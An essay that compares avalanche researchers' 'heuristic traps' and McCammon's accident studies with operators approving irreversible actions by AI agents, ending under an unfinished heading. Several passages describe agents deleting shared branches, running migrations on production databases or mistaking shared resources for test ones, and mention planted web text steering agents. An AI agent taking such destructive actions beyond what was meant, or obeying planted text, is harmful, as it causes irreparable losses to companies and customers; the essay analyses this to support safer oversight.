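# Heuristic traps in human approval of irreversible AI agent actions

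## The decision to allow an irreversible action, and why avalanches are a useful comparison

A heuristic trap is a rule of thumb that usually works well but is badly misleading about a particular hazard. The term comes from avalanche research, where it offers one explanation of why trained and experienced skiers enter slopes that show obvious signs of danger. People who run AI agents face a similar decision when an agent is about to delete files or change a live database and someone has to allow or stop it. Most of these decisions turn out well whether or not they were made carefully, but a few cause irreparable losses. Avalanche researchers have studied that pattern for decades and developed simple procedures for deciding when to turn back.

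### Agents and permissions

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent carries out tasks by taking actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other programs over a network or messaging other agents. In a sample of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) from Anthropic's customers, software engineering was the largest use, accounting for nearly half. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also describes agents that manage files and complete tasks across several applications.

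The operator is the person who sets an agent to work and decides what it may do. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, illustrates the main ways to make that decision. In its Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network and displays a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse that one action.

An operator who tires of answering prompts can give a standing permission, which approves a whole class of actions in advance so that no prompt appears. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists one way to do this, which is to answer a prompt with "Yes, don't ask again". A standing permission can be as narrow as a rule that lets the agent run code formatters, or as broad as one that opens the whole command line and so covers almost anything the operator's own account can do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*,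 many users set up such blanket rules for convenience.

The operator can also switch prompts off. Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions" option removes nearly all of them. Auto mode is an intermediate option in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the operator's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic, by November 2026 current versions of Claude Code started ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode unless configured otherwise. An operator who keeps that default still makes a permission decision, but only once, before knowing what the agent will try to do.

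### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense, using the backups and tools at hand, so the same command can be reversible on a machine that has a backup and irreversible on one that doesn't.

Suppose an agent overwrites a source file under version control, a system that stores earlier versions of a project. If the new text is bad, the operator can restore the last stored version in seconds and lose at most the changes made since. Auto mode relies on this when it lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. One reason Anthropic gives is that people can review those edits through version control.

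Suppose the agent deletes a production database, the live store of a company's customer records. A backup job runs every night, but nobody has ever restored anything from it. The backup may be complete, or it may lack half the tables, have stopped updating in March, or sit in the same storage account that the agent has just emptied. The operator will find out only when the company needs it. An operator deciding whether to approve a deletion does best to assume that an untested backup won't work.

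Other effects cannot be undone because they have reached someone outside the company. The company cannot take back a delivered email or retrieve confidential data that a stranger has copied. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions among its customers appeared irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions one at a time, with little view of the systems behind them, and so had little means of telling whether a deleted table had a good backup. Even so, at that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 that appeared irreversible.

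An operator often can't tell from a command's wording whether it can be undone. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work in version control. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on a personal machine. In another incident, an agent attempted to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic also describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. An operator who checks only whether the command sounds sensible would miss the danger in all these cases, because it lies in what the command acts on.

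### Slab avalanches and the danger scale

The dangerous part of a snow slope is also hidden. Slab avalanches cause over 90% of avalanche deaths, according to *Avalanche types*, a guide from the Swiss Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF). A slab is a layer of snow that holds together and rests on a weaker layer. A skier's weight can start a small fracture in the weak layer. The fracture spreads quickly along that layer, and the whole slab comes loose over a large area, often with the skier in the middle. Sometimes the trigger point is outside the slab.

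Schweizer and Lütschg (2000), in *Measurements of human-triggered avalanches from the Swiss Alps*, analysed 636 cases from ten winters. The median slab was modest in size, at 50 metres wide and 45 centimetres thick, on a slope of 38 degrees. Where investigators found a distinct weak layer, it was usually no more than a centimetre thick. In fewer than about one in ten cases, the avalanche came down on a slope that someone had skied very recently, so earlier tracks did not guarantee safety.

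Most people who die in avalanches die in one that they or their companions set off. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at approximately 90% of fatal accidents. That number comes from Swiss data in which Schweizer and Lütschg found the 90% only among people killed during recreation in terrain that no ski area controls. This group made up more than nine tenths of all the victims, so the share among all Swiss avalanche deaths in those years was at least about four in five. The figure matters for the comparison with agents because it shows that the harm usually follows directly from a human decision, and the avalanche would probably not have caught the party if they had stayed off the slope.

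Forecasters in North America warn skiers with a danger rating on five levels: Low, Moderate, Considerable, High and Extreme. Parks Canada's *North American public avalanche danger scale* bases the rating on how likely, large and widespread avalanches are. At High, people are very likely to trigger avalanches, and forecasters advise against travel in avalanche terrain. At Extreme, they advise avoiding such terrain entirely. At Considerable, the middle level, conditions are dangerous and forecasters advise evaluating the snowpack carefully, which leaves the choice to the traveller. The rating also covers a whole region, while a party has to decide about a single slope.

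### Rules of thumb and base rates

People usually make such a choice using heuristics, rules of thumb that are quicker than fully weighing the evidence. McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, points out that heuristics work well for routine risks such as driving or using a crosswalk. For avalanches, however, McCammon considers some of these rules irrelevant and others dangerously misleading.

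McCammon's example is the death of his friend Steve, an experienced skier with avalanche training. On a stormy day with high avalanche danger, Steve's party of three chose a route that dozens of people cross every season and that Steve had visited less than a week before. An avalanche from above caught all three as they crossed a shallow slope among trees. Relying on what was safe last time works well at a road junction, but on snow the hazard can change completely while the place stays the same. Similarly, an operator who has approved the same clean-up command ten times may approve it again because it was fine before, even though this time it empties a shared folder.

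A story like this cannot show that familiarity makes people less safe, and neither can a thousand of them. For that one needs the base rate: how common something is in the whole population, including the cases where nothing went wrong. Suppose that 80% of avalanche accidents happen to parties on familiar ground. Write *a* for that share and *b* for the share of all trips that take place on familiar ground. The risk of a trip on familiar ground, relative to one on unfamiliar ground, is then

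[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

If half of all trips are on familiar ground, the ratio is 4, and familiar slopes are four times as dangerous per trip. If 80% are, the ratio is 1 and familiarity makes no difference. If 90% are, it falls to about 0.44, and familiar slopes are less than half as dangerous. The accident records are identical in all three cases because they provide *a* but not *b*. A collection of agent disasters has the same gap. Knowing that the operator had approved similar commands before each disaster would reveal little without knowing how often operators have also approved similar commands before when nothing goes wrong.

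### Why experience teaches the wrong lesson

Whether practice corrects a bad rule of thumb depends on the feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. The physician examined patients partly by feeling their tongues, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

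That doctor worked in a wicked learning environment, one where feedback on decisions is missing or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it ties each result to the judgment that produced it. Hogarth and colleagues define the two by comparing two sets of information: L, what a person learns from, and T, the target to which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if L and T match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. L may lack part of T, T may have shrunk to a part of L without the person noticing, or the two may overlap only partly or not at all. In their running example, a manager who hires by test score never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is.

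Avalanche researchers describe avalanche terrain as wicked in this sense, and the same reasoning extends to approving irreversible actions. In both settings, people decide repeatedly, the loss is rare and severe, and a careless choice usually ends well. An operator's L consists almost entirely of approvals that did no harm, while T includes the one that will cause harm. Operators learn even less from refusals. A party that turns back seldom learns whether the slope would have slid, and an operator who refuses a deletion does not see what it would have destroyed. T also changes when new snow falls overnight, or when an operator starts working with a new version of the model or a project that holds live credentials. Hogarth and colleagues note that people tend to assume by default that the two sets match, and that when the mismatch is systematic, a larger sample may not help. Partly for arithmetic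 reasons, a long run of safe outcomes proves less than most people expect.

Agent work has a further complication that the avalanche case mostly lacks. The great majority of an agent's actions are reversible, and many of the mistakes among them show up quickly, as when a test fails and the operator restores the file. From such work, operators can reasonably learn to approve actions and fix any problems later. That rule fails only for the few actions that can't be undone, and the prompts for those may look much like the others.

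Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had earlier applied the idea to people who run large computer systems in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. These systems have so many possible states that no operator can have seen them all. Brooker concludes that people in a wicked environment will make errors however well they use what they know, so designers should make systems as kind as they can. The post does not discuss agents or permission prompts.

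No published study appears to apply the avalanche findings to agent permissions, though this is based on a single search. The argument therefore combines research on avalanche decisions with research on computer users, and findings from the first are only hypotheses about the second. They might not carry over for several reasons. An operator may answer dozens of prompts in a morning, while a skier decides about only a handful of slopes in a day. Skiers also bear the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas an operator's mistakes often harm customers who never saw the prompts. An attacker can plant text in a web page to steer an agent towards harm, a danger with no equivalent on snow. Finally, skiers can't repair a weak layer from the top of a slope, but an operator asked to approve a deletion can first test last night's backup by restoring it to a spare machine. If the restore works, the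 deletion is no longer irreversible.

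## McCammon's study of 715 avalanche accidents

The accident that killed McCammon's friend Steve Carruthers, who was 37, happened on 12 February 1995 in Utah's Wasatch Mountains. Carruthers and two companions had set out to cross the divide between two canyons. According to Herbert, in *Heuristics Revealed*, a storm had dropped almost 60 centimetres of snow the day before. Two hours into the tour they met another party, talked for about five minutes and agreed that everyone would be all right if they chose their routes carefully.

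According to The Snowy Torrents, a published series of American accident accounts, a group ahead of Carruthers's party had voted three to one to take a lower route. Carruthers's party saw the group's tracks leading down into the basin, but broke its own trail through deep, windblown snow across the face of Gobblers Knob. The party was on a slope of 25 to 30 degrees when the slab came down. The slab was about 60 centimetres deep and 38 metres wide, on a 37-degree slope, according to the Utah Avalanche Center's *Accident* (2024).

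McCammon doubted those who said afterwards that the party had been reckless. On a ski lift a few weeks earlier, Carruthers had told him that his reckless days were over and that he now cared more about coming home to his wife and small daughter. *Big Cottonwood Avalanche Was Unsuspicious Killer*, in the Mountain Times, called the route common and not overly hazardous. McCammon, an engineer with a doctorate who also taught wilderness skills, began reading research on risk and collecting accident records to learn how a skilled person could see obvious signs of danger and carry on.

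### From four traps to six

*Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2002) examined four traps: familiarity, social proof (judging something safe because other people do it), commitment, and scarcity (valuing something more because someone else may get it first). Sources differ on the size of the sample. McCammon's abstract and Tanous's (2003) newspaper column about the paper, *When rules of thumb betray us*, both mention 598 accidents. *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* (Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues, 2020) gives 622 accidents involving 1,180 people.

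For the 2004 paper, McCammon extended the records to 2003, bringing the total to 715 recreational accidents, all in the United States. The records came from the files of the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, published accident accounts, forecasters' annual reports, newspapers and the internet. He replaced social proof with social facilitation, a change in risk-taking when others are present, and renamed commitment "consistency". He also added two traps, acceptance and the expert halo. The initials of the six traps spell FACETS, with T for "first tracks", another name for scarcity.

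### The exposure score

To measure how much danger each party had accepted, McCammon gave it an exposure score, which is the number of avalanche hazard signs present out of seven. He chose signs that victims, witnesses and investigators could all have seen easily, so that the score would depend less on who wrote the report.

| Sign | What counted | Share of the 715 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious path | Terrain with visible marks of past avalanches, or a known avalanche path | 82% |
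| Recent loading | More than 15 cm of new snow, or wind, in the last 48 hours | 66% |
| Terrain trap | Cliffs, gullies or dense trees that made the slide worse | 58% |
| Posted hazard | A regional danger rating of Considerable or above | 55% |
| Recent avalanches | Slides in the immediate area in the last 48 hours | 35% |
| Thaw | Rain or temperatures above freezing | 20% |
| Instability | Cracking, collapsing or hollow-sounding snow, or poor test results | 17% |

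These shares add up to an average of about 3.3 signs per accident. Almost three quarters of the accidents had at least three signs, and McCammon could not confirm for any accident that all seven were absent. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count leaves out any signs that no one recorded.

McCammon then looked for trap cues, observable circumstances such as familiar terrain that suggest a trap may be at work. For each trap, he compared the scores of accidents with and without the cue. If the trap is real, accidents with the cue should have higher scores on average. Suppose a party usually turns back once it notices four danger signs, but on its home slope carries on until it notices six. An avalanche may catch it before it turns back in either place, but the accidents on the home slope will have higher scores on average because the party was willing to go on in worse conditions.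 If familiarity had no effect on the party's judgment, the averages should be about equal.

Unlike a count of how many victims showed a cue, this design doesn't need the number of safe trips, because it compares accidents with other accidents. But a higher score can also have more ordinary causes. Parties may set goals on days with fresh snow, when several of the danger signs are already present. Thorough accident reports tend to include more danger signs and more details about the party. And if one kind of slope slides only in worse conditions, accidents there will have higher scores however well the skiers judge the snow.

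### Familiarity

Of the 267 accidents where McCammon could classify the terrain, 211 were on terrain familiar to the party and 56 were not. Across all parties, scores were significantly higher on familiar terrain, meaning that chance would produce such a difference at most 5% of the time. The rise was most pronounced among parties with advanced avalanche training, who exposed themselves to about as much hazard on familiar slopes as parties with little or no training.

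McCammon allows that these parties may have had good reasons, since skiers often know a familiar slope's shape and avalanche history, and regular traffic can stabilise the snow. But because so many of the accidents happened on familiar slopes, he concludes that the parties greatly overestimated how much safer those slopes were. This inference is weak without a base rate for how often people ski familiar slopes. The 211 familiar cases are 79% of those he could classify, and Tanous gives 69% on "very familiar" slopes for the 2002 version, but neither share alone shows that familiar slopes are dangerous. Herbert reasons in much the same way when he treats the larger number of accidents in known terrain as evidence that the skiers' expertise may have hurt them.

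The comparison of exposure scores is better evidence. If traffic stabilises a slope, the slope may slide only in worse conditions, which could raise the scores on familiar ground without any error of judgment. But this should affect novices and experts alike, and McCammon found the clearest rise among the experts. For people who run agents, this result raises the possibility that those who know a system best check least when they work on it.

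### Commitment

Sticking to an earlier decision saves people from reconsidering it every time something changes. It becomes a trap when the wish to be consistent outweighs new evidence of danger. McCammon counted a party as highly committed if it was pursuing a stated goal or had some reason to press on, such as approaching darkness. He compared 253 such cases with 138 in which the party had no particular goal and was out for routine recreation.

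The committed parties had significantly higher scores. The difference was clearest in parties of more than four people. It was only marginally significant among parties of three and parties with basic or advanced training, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference up to 10% of the time.

McCammon anticipated the objection that new snow makes people eager and slopes dangerous at the same time. He compared the official danger ratings for committed parties with those for the others and found no significant difference. This makes the commitment result one of the more convincing in the paper, but the ratings cover whole regions, so the committed parties may still have been on more dangerous slopes. His information about goals also came from accounts written after the accidents, when it is easy to link a missed warning to a fixed plan.

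The definition is too broad to apply to agents as it stands, because nearly every operator who gives an agent a task has a stated goal. Time pressure, such as needing a database migration done before the office closes, would distinguish better between cases.

### The expert halo

Many recreational parties have an informal leader, who may know the most about avalanches or may just be the oldest, the best skier or the most assertive. The expert halo is the tendency to credit the leader with avalanche skill because they make a good general impression. McCammon compared 133 accidents involving parties with a clear leader to 465 involving parties with no leader or unclear leadership.

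Parties with a leader had significantly higher scores, and the difference was large when the leader had little or no avalanche training. Untrained parties without a leader, which presumably decided by consensus, exposed themselves to less hazard than untrained parties that followed one. Trained leaders did not make significantly worse decisions than trained groups that decided together. Among parties with leaders, larger ones also exposed themselves to significantly more hazard. McCammon connects this with classic experiments on conformity, in which the pressure to agree rises most when the majority grows to between two and four people.

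The group of 465 is a weakness because it includes every accident whose report did not make the leadership clear. Brief reports probably ended up there more often, and they also mention fewer danger signs, so some of the overall difference may reflect only how much investigators wrote. Report length does not explain as easily why the difference was large under unskilled leaders and absent under skilled ones.

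Operators may give an agent a similar halo. Someone who has watched it write excellent code for a week may also trust its judgment on whether last night's backup is complete. In the accidents McCammon studied, following a leader was associated with riskier choices when the leader lacked skill in judging avalanche hazard, whatever their other skills.

### The presence of other people

The 2002 paper treated encounters with other parties as a source of social proof. Tanous reports that victims who had met similar people before the accident had taken greater risks than those who had met no one. In 21% of the accidents, the person who triggered the avalanche was not the first on the slope, and in 204 of the 598 accidents the slope already had tracks, but neither figure comes with a base rate.

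Social facilitation, the trap that replaced it in 2004, leads people who are confident of their skill to take more risks when others are around, and people who lack confidence to take fewer. McCammon's everyday example is moguls, the bumps that skilled skiers like to turn on. The best ones tend to form directly under ski lifts, where people are watching.

McCammon compared 211 parties that had met others before the accident with 97 that had met no one. Those that had met others had significantly higher scores. Parties with formal avalanche training took on significantly more hazard after meeting others, while those without it took on slightly less, a marginally significant difference. He considers this pattern strong evidence for social facilitation. Simple imitation explains it less well, because it would be expected to affect novices at least as much as experts.

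McCammon notes that places where people meet are often popular, and that heavy use may have made their slopes somewhat safer. He also reports that at least 63% of the accidents happened in well-travelled areas, so popularity did not guarantee safety.

An operator usually answers prompts alone, so the 2004 trap may matter less for agents than the earlier trap it replaced. A programmer is more likely to think a standing permission is safe because everyone on the team has granted it. McCammon's data offer little support for the earlier trap. Carruthers's party is not a clear example of it either, since the three saw another group's tracks and went a different way.

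### Acceptance and scarcity

The acceptance trap is the tendency to do things that may win the approval of people one likes or respects. McCammon tested one form of it, which he calls gender acceptance, by comparing 109 mixed parties with 371 all-male ones. The mixed parties had significantly higher scores, and the difference stood out among parties that knew about avalanches but had no formal training. McCammon suggests that the men may have been trying to impress the women, though the records contain no direct evidence of motives. He notes that women were slightly less likely than men to be caught and seemed to avoid the parties that had the largest share of members caught.

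To test for scarcity, McCammon compared two groups of parties that had met others on their trip, 31 headed for untracked slopes and 180 headed for tracked ones. Those headed for untracked slopes had ignored significantly more signs of hazard. Among parties that had met no one, tracks made no measurable difference to the number of signs ignored, which fits the idea that competition makes people hurry.

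The same check that supported the commitment result weakens the scarcity result. Official danger ratings were significantly higher when scarcity cues were present, which McCammon reads as a sign that the temptation grows with the hazard. But a rating of Considerable or above is itself one of the seven signs in the score, and a higher rating usually means more of the others too. The parties seeking fresh snow may have been out on worse days, and 31 parties are too few to tell.

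### Several cues at once

McCammon also compared the number of the six cues present in each accident with its exposure score. He used the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Across all 715 accidents it was 0.42, so parties facing more cues had generally accepted more hazard. Where the records showed the party's training, judged by its most skilled member, the correlation was higher for parties with more training.

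| Training | What it meant | Accidents | Correlation between cues and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training and no awareness of the hazard | 164 | 0.29 |
| Aware | General awareness, but no precautions | 114 | 0.34 |
| Basic | Formal training and deliberate group precautions | 134 | 0.35 |
| Advanced | Extensive training and continual attention to the hazard | 72 | 0.56 |

The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with the other, is about 8% for untrained parties and 31% for those with advanced training. A standard test suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.29 and 0.56 only about 2% of the time. The differences among the three lower levels are too small to draw conclusions from.

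Reporting may account for part of the pattern. McCammon acknowledges that well-documented accidents have fuller records of both cues and danger signs, which pushes the correlation up. He argues that the pattern is unlikely to be merely an artefact, given the increase with training. This argument would be stronger if reports were equally detailed at every level of training. *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, an earlier study by McCammon, found that reports of collapsing snow became more common with training. He suspected that trained people were more likely to report it, but judged the effect on that study's results to be minor.

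The results also call for caution because testing six traps at four levels of training makes 24 comparisons. At the 10% threshold, two or three of these would be expected to show an effect by chance alone. McCammon mostly treated the traps as independent and did not test how they combine, which would have meant examining 63 combinations.

People alone and parties of six to ten had exposed themselves to significantly more hazard than parties of four or of more than ten. Parties of one or two seemed relatively immune to all six traps, so the cues don't seem to explain why people alone took so much hazard. Parties of three or four responded to leaders and to the presence of others, and larger ones responded mainly to goals and leaders. The apparent immunity of people alone makes it harder to apply the traps to operators, most of whom probably answer permission prompts alone.

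In Carruthers's accident, McCammon identifies at least four cues: a clear objective, a familiar route, a companion whom the others considered more knowledgeable, and a meeting with another party. He writes that nobody will ever know for sure, but thinks it very likely that the traps were the real cause of death. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because three friends heading for a well-known pass on a winter Sunday would probably encounter most of those cues even on a day without an avalanche.

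### What training did and did not change

Lack of knowledge does not explain most of these accidents. Of the 484 parties whose training McCammon could establish, about 43% had at least one member with formal avalanche training, and about two thirds were aware of the hazard. Exposure scores did not fall significantly as training increased.

The earlier study helps to explain this, because McCammon had counted precautions as well as hazards. It covered 344 accidents in which he knew the victims' training. A party got a point for each of six precautions, such as wearing radio beacons that help rescuers find buried people, having a plan and exposing as few people as possible at a time. With *H* for the number of hazard signs and *M* for the number of precautions, he defined relative risk as

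*H* / (1 + *M*).

Untrained parties had a median of 2.1 hazard signs and 1.1 precautions, for a relative risk of 1.0. Parties with basic training had the most hazard signs, at 2.6, and a relative risk of about 0.8. Parties with advanced training had the same 2.1 hazard signs as untrained parties but took 3.4 precautions, for a relative risk of about 0.48. The apparent improvement came entirely from precautions, not from staying off dangerous slopes. McCammon points out that the formula is only a rough index, and it does not give anyone's actual chance of an accident.

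One possible reason is risk homeostasis, the theory that people who learn to manage a hazard take more chances until their overall risk returns to its previous level. McCammon thought this probably contributed, especially after a first course, but the fall in relative risk does not fit the pure theory. In the 2004 paper he suggested that trained victims had used their skills to reach better snow in dangerous conditions. An operator who has learned to make good backups could likewise use them to justify approving more deletions.

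Twenty years later, the pattern among victims looked similar. *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon and McNeil, 2024) examined 240 fatal accidents among backcountry skiers and snowboarders between 1974 and 2024. Among parties that had avalanche education, took deliberate precautions or showed some skill at rescue, over 90% were on slopes that the day's forecast placed in the most dangerous category. Over 60% were on slopes in that category that were also obvious avalanche paths above terrain traps. McCammon and McNeil suspect overconfidence but don't claim to have shown it.

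Avalanche training may still reduce risk despite these findings. McCammon and McNeil cite a conservative estimate that backcountry use in the United States had grown eightfold since 1995, while deaths stayed roughly constant. If so, the risk per trip fell a great deal, and researchers credit education along with better forecasts and equipment.

### McCammon's limits and his advice to teachers

McCammon acknowledges the main limits of the 2004 study. Accident records can show that cues and exposure are correlated, but not that the cues caused anyone to take more risk. Establishing that would require controlled experiments on people in avalanche terrain, which he calls problematic. The accident victims he studied may also have been unusually prone to poor decisions. He therefore calls his conclusions preliminary, though he finds support for many of them in experiments from other fields. Later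 researchers tested some of the traps using hypothetical choices.

He also concedes that two of the cues may be informative, because familiar slopes and slopes in busy areas may be slightly safer. Highly trained victims seemed to rely most on these two cues, and when the cues were present, such parties accepted on average three to four more danger signs out of seven. If McCammon is right, the experts' error was to let a small and uncertain advantage outweigh several obvious warnings. A rule to ignore familiarity altogether would discard some useful knowledge.

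McCammon thought that teaching more psychology probably wouldn't reduce accidents much on its own. Trained victims had trouble applying what they already knew. They had passed recent avalanches and entered terrain traps that they knew how to recognise. The methods taught in courses were often slow and tedious and could give ambiguous answers, while the rules of thumb were quick and usually did no harm. He asked teachers to turn their knowledge into simple decision tools that could compete with those rules. Such a tool would only need to be more accurate than the social cues that most victims seemed to rely on. McCammon later helped to develop one, the Obvious Clues Method.

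His later remarks express more doubt. In *Human Factors in Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2009) described practical knowledge of how to counter human error as still in its infancy. In an interview with Shaul and Mann, *Ian McCammon Interview, Part 1*, he pointed out that well-funded programmes on sex and drugs had achieved only modest results, and questioned whether more information about human factors would make skiers safer. He also said that checklists might backfire by leading people to see accidents as a normal part of the activity, or to believe that a hazard is under control because a checklist for it exists. He wanted researchers to find out which features of a checklist help in the field.

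## Whether the traps cause accidents: experiments and criticism

By 2020, avalanche teachers had relied on McCammon's traps for more than fifteen years, and Johnson and colleagues objected that hardly anyone had checked them. They credited McCammon with drawing attention to human decisions and with stating many of the limits of his own work. They mainly criticized the courses and magazines that later presented a preliminary finding about accident victims as if it described skiers in general.

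### What accident records leave out

Most avalanches enter the records because someone needed rescue or medical treatment. The records omit unreported slides and every bad decision on a slope that happened to hold. Johnson and colleagues conclude that victims are a narrow and unusual part of the skiing population, and that studying victims alone can't show how other people decide.

They also point out that nobody knew how common the traps were among skiers who came home safely. Suppose that 100,000 parties go out in a winter, and 90% of them have a goal for the day. If 90 of the parties with a goal and 10 of those without one have an accident, the accident rate is one in 1,000 for both groups, so having a goal makes no difference to the risk. But a teacher who reads only the accident reports may well conclude that goals are dangerous, because 90 of the 100 parties in them had one.

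Training raises the same problem, because accident records can include many trained victims even if avalanche courses reduce risk. If people who take a course go touring three times as often as others, and the course halves their risk on each tour, they will still have one and a half times as many accidents per person.

Even the danger signs in McCammon's exposure score need a base rate. The regional danger rating was Considerable or above in 55% of his accidents, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often people tour on such days. *Avalanche Risk Perception in a Sample of Backcountry Recreationists* (Marengo, 2018) surveyed 522 people in northern Italy, and about 44% named Considerable as the danger level they had gone out in most often that winter. Italian skiers in the 2010s may differ from American ones in the 1980s, and a person's most frequent danger level doesn't show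 what share of their trips took place at that level. Still, the answers suggest that people often tour without an accident when the rating is Considerable.

Johnson and colleagues raise two further problems with the records. McCammon pooled three decades of accidents, during which the number of skiers grew, courses and forecasts became more common, and better rescue equipment probably kept some accidents out of the records. A trap could have mattered more in one decade than in another, and the pooled figures would not show it. The reports also describe whole parties, though one person may have made the decision. McCammon classified a party's training by its most skilled member, so a party classified as "advanced" could have followed a beginner onto the slope.

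Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after it has happened, affects both survivors and investigators. Responsible forecasters don't predict the exact slope and hour of an avalanche, but once people know where one happened, details that were ambiguous at the time look like warnings. McCammon's choice of easily visible danger signs offers some protection, since a metre of new snow is visible whether or not an avalanche follows. His trap cues, such as commitment and leadership, are more vulnerable to the bias because they depend on accounts people gave after the accident.

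### What McCammon's comparison can and cannot show

The base-rate objection only partly undermines McCammon's comparison of exposure scores. If a cue had no effect on judgment, average scores should be about the same with or without it, however common the cue is. Johnson and colleagues remark that 99% of all skiers might use the same rules of thumb. This is a good objection to a count of cues, but a weaker one to a difference in scores.

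The comparison still can't establish that a cue makes accidents more likely. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 parties know an area well and 1,000 are new to it. Of the locals, 950 use their knowledge to avoid avalanche slopes, and 50 ski them with five danger signs present. Of the newcomers, 500 end up on the slopes with three signs present. If the chance of an accident is 2% with five signs and 1% with three, the locals will have one accident and the newcomers five. The locals' accident has the higher exposure score, so familiarity looks like a trap. But the locals as a group had a fifth as many accidents, because most of them avoided the slopes and so never entered the records.

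McCammon's data can't distinguish this situation from one in which familiarity endangers everyone, and neither could a collection of agent disasters. An experienced operator's worst approvals might be more reckless than a beginner's even if experience prevented far more losses than it caused.

### Traps without agreed measures

Psychologists use "heuristic" for a shortcut that saves effort by using less information. Johnson and colleagues argue that most of McCammon's six traps don't fit that description and are better called biases, habits or effects of being in a group. A bigger problem is the lack of a measure for the traps. It is unclear how many visits make a slope familiar, whether the skier has to know the snow or only the terrain, and whether it is enough for one member of the party to have been there before. A party that meets another may start to compete with it, or may learn from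 it that the snow cracked on the next ridge, but both meetings fall into the same category.

Without agreed answers, two researchers could classify the same accident differently, and a failure to reproduce a result would prove little. Johnson and colleagues proposed a shared bank of survey questions. They also warned that a wrong list of causes can do harm, because it takes up teaching time and is hard for teachers to drop once it is in their materials. Anyone studying familiarity among operators will also need an agreed definition, since a command with familiar wording can delete something the operator has never deleted before.

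### Two experiments with imagined slopes

Experiments can avoid the problem of missing base rates because the researcher decides who sees a cue. In a vignette experiment, participants read short descriptions of a situation and say what they would do, and the researcher systematically varies the details. If people who read that a slope is familiar are more willing to ski it than people who read that it is unfamiliar, and the two groups are otherwise alike on average, the familiarity caused the difference in their answers.

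Furman, Shooter and Schumann ran such an experiment in 2010 with 266 students on introductory avalanche courses in the United States. Each student read six descriptions of a group about to ski a 33-degree slope. The descriptions varied in the danger rating, from Low to High, and in which of McCammon's six traps were present. Students said they were more likely to ski when they had skied the terrain many times, when they were highly committed to the line, when a clear leader suggested it, when the snow was untracked and when they had met other parties on the way. Whether the group was mixed-gender made no difference. The danger rating affected their answers more than any of the traps did.

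These results support five of the six traps as influences on stated choices, even after controlling for each person's general willingness to take risks. They can't be used to test McCammon's suggestion that trained people are more susceptible, because everyone in the sample was taking the same kind of beginners' course.

Marengo, Monaci and Miceli (2017), in *Winter recreationists' self-reported likelihood of skiing backcountry slopes*, put similar questions to 376 people in northern Italy, varying the danger rating, the steepness, the safety equipment, the skier's familiarity with the slope and whether it already had tracks. Again the danger rating mattered most. Familiarity and existing tracks each made people more willing to ski.

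The two experiments agree about familiarity but disagree about tracks. American students preferred untracked snow, as the scarcity trap predicts. The Italians preferred a slope that someone had already skied, which looks more like social proof, the trap that McCammon dropped in 2004. Johnson and colleagues count both results as evidence for scarcity, but the Italian one suggests the opposite. The samples and the wording differed, and tracks can suggest both that the best snow has gone and that the slope held.

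Marengo's 2018 report used the same design with the 522 people mentioned above. They rated how likely they would be to ski, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

| Change in the description | Change in stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Danger Low instead of High | +3.09 |
| Danger Moderate instead of High | +2.28 |
| Avalanche beacon available | +1.97 |
| Slope under 30° instead of over 40° | +1.42 |
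| Danger Considerable instead of High | +0.92 |
| Slope already tracked | +0.34 |
| Slope familiar | +0.32 |

Familiarity affected people about a tenth as much as the change from High to Low danger. The beacon had six times the effect of familiarity, although a beacon only helps companions find a buried skier and doesn't prevent avalanches. Part of this effect may reflect good sense, since 84% of those who answered a question about equipment always carried a beacon and would have considered a trip without one badly prepared. Rescue equipment may also encourage people to accept more danger. McCammon's six traps don't cover that possibility, which could matter more in this experiment than either of the traps tested.

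Marengo and colleagues also found that people who had been in an avalanche accident were more willing to ski, and suggested that surviving one builds confidence. Marengo found no such link in the larger sample. The two samples may overlap, so the familiarity and tracks results from the larger sample do not independently confirm those from the first.

The weight that participants gave to the danger rating should also be discounted somewhat, because these participants were likely to answer according to it. The American students were on courses that teach people to use the forecast. The people in the larger Italian sample were recruited through the Facebook page of a mountain safety foundation; 80% had taken an avalanche safety course, and 92% said they read the bulletin before every tour.

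A heuristic trap must also mislead people, not just influence them, and neither experiment shows that the participants were wrong to be reassured. Recently skied slopes made up a small share of the Swiss avalanches that Schweizer and Lütschg studied, so a skier may be right to take some comfort from tracks. A stricter test would measure whether people take more comfort than the evidence justifies, or whether people on familiar ground pay less attention to a rating of High, as McCammon feared.

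### What people say and where they ski

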